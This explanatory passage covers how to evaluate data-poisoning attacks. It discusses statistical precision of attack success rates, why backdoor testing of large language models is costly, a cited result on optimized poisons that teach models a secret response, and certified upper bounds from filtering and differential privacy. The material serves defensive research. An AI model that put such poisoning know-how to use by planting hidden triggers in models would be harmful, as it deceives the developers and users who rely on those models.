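In the CutMix experiment by Borgnia and colleagues, the adapted attack did worse than the unadapted one, with a success rate of 60% instead of 75%. The evaluator needs to know how precise these rates are to tell whether adaptation really hurt the attack.

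If each rate came from $n$ independent runs, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval for the true success rate. With $\hat p$ as the measured rate and $z=1.96$, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 20 runs, the intervals are about 53% to 89% for the unadapted attack and 39% to 78% for the adapted one, so they overlap heavily. If both attacks had a true success rate of 67.5%, their measured rates would differ by at least 15 points in either direction in about 40% of such experiments.

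But the number of runs is uncertain, because several rates in the same set of results aren't multiples of 5%. A rate of exactly 1% would fit 100 runs, and 81.25% would fit 16 or 80.

With 100 independent trials per attack, the intervals would narrow to about 66–82% and 50–69%, and a difference of 15 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. But several victims trained on the same poisons aren't independent trials, because the attack tends to succeed on all of them when the target is easy. Twenty targets with five victims each could give an interval almost as wide as one from 20 single runs.

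A repeat experiment would need about 150 independent runs per attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 75% and 60%. Using the same targets, wrong labels and victim seeds for both attacks could reduce that number, because each pair of runs would share much of its random variation.

If the reversal persisted, the evaluator could look for the cause by first testing both sets of poisons on victims that don't use CutMix. If the adapted poisons were weaker there too, the new surrogate would be a likely cause. The evaluator could then run the more complete CutMix attack outlined earlier and give the attacker the victim's boxes in advance. If the attack worked with known boxes but still failed with secret ones after averaging over many draws, that would support Borgnia and colleagues' explanation that the unpredictable boxes provide real protection.

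### When retraining is too expensive

This procedure is practical for small image classifiers but not for the largest language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a rigorous backdoor evaluation traditionally requires training models from scratch, with and without the poison. One training run for a leading language model can cost millions of dollars. Developers also train these models in several stages, and a later stage can overwrite a poison from an earlier one, so testing a single stage may give the wrong answer.

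Rando and colleagues also argue that researchers lack a good notion of what makes a language model poison effective and can't optimize such poisons. This seems too strong as a general claim, since in 2025 Bouaziz and colleagues optimized text that taught a secret response to language models trained from scratch. But this doesn't show that the optimization would work through a defense or at the scale of a leading model.

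An evaluator can run the full procedure on a small model and then test the poisons on a few larger ones. Success on the larger models would still show that the attack works. Failure would be harder to interpret than in the image experiments, because the poisons might have failed to transfer between model sizes. Rando and colleagues recommend studying narrow, well-defined problems when the aim is scientific understanding. For poisoning, that could mean one chosen response, one training stage and a fixed number of altered documents.

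### Upper bounds on what any poison can do

A mathematical upper bound limits the damage from every permitted poison, including those that no optimizer has found. Steinhardt and colleagues derived one in 2017 for victims who filter their data and then train a linear classifier with a convex loss. Let $n$ be the number of clean points and $\epsilon n$ the number of poisons. If the filter's feasible set $\mathcal F$ is fixed, then for any model $\theta$ the victim's total training loss, divided by $n$, is at most

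$$U(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

The victim picks the model with the lowest training loss, so its training loss can't exceed that of $\theta$ on the same data. Each poison adds at most $\theta$'s loss on the worst point that passes the filter. For example, if $\theta$ has an average loss of 0.04 on clean data and a loss of 0.2 on that worst point, and $\epsilon=0.3$, the bound is $0.04+0.3\times0.2=0.10$. The hinge loss is at least 1 for every misclassified point, so the victim would misclassify at most 10% of the clean training data.

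The defender can try different models $\theta$ to find the lowest bound. Steinhardt and colleagues did this with their attack described earlier, which adds the worst feasible point at each step, so the same run gives both an upper bound on the damage and an amount of damage that is achievable.

One experiment used a filter that knew the true class means. With 30% poison, the bound guaranteed an error of at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish images. The attack almost reached the bound on training loss for both datasets, which leaves little room for a stronger attack. A standard gradient attack did much worse and seemed to get stuck in local minima. Without the bound or the better attack, an evaluator could not have told how much the gradient attack understated the damage.

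On two text datasets, Enron and IMDB, the gap between the attack and the bound was large. The IMDB attack still raised test error from 12% to 23% with only 3% poison, even though the filter used the true means. Part of the gap arose because the method for finding whole-number word counts was approximate, so the strongest possible attack could lie anywhere between the attack found and the bound.

The guarantee holds only if training and test loss are similar, the filter keeps the clean points that matter, and the victim reaches the minimum of a convex loss, which excludes ordinary neural networks. It also covers only the filter it was computed for. On MNIST-1-7, the guaranteed maximum error was 7% with fixed class means, but poisoning the means raised the error to 40%. With up to 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that filters fitted to poisoned data protected both image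 datasets.

Differential privacy gives a bound that also covers neural networks. If changing one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, changing $k$ examples can multiply it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019), by Ma, Zhu and Hsu, uses this factor to limit the effect of poisoning. If $q$ is the probability that the attacker's goal occurs after clean training and $p$ is the probability after poisoning, then for $\delta=0$

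$$p\le e^{k\varepsilon}q.$$

For five poisons at $\varepsilon=1$, the factor is already 148. If clean training produces the attacker's desired misclassification 0.1% of the time, five poisons can raise that rate to at most 14.8%. But if the clean rate is 1%, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A nonzero $\delta$ weakens the bound further.

An attacker who controls 1% of CIFAR-10 has 500 poisons, which at $\varepsilon=1$ gives a factor of about $10^{217}$. Keeping the factor to 10 would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.005, far below the values of 1 and 8 used in the audits. The formula allows for worst-case examples and assumes that each additional poison has the largest possible effect, so real attacks may do much less damage. But at ordinary privacy settings, a victim facing hundreds of poisons has to rely on experiments, which are less informative when the attacks they test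 are weak.
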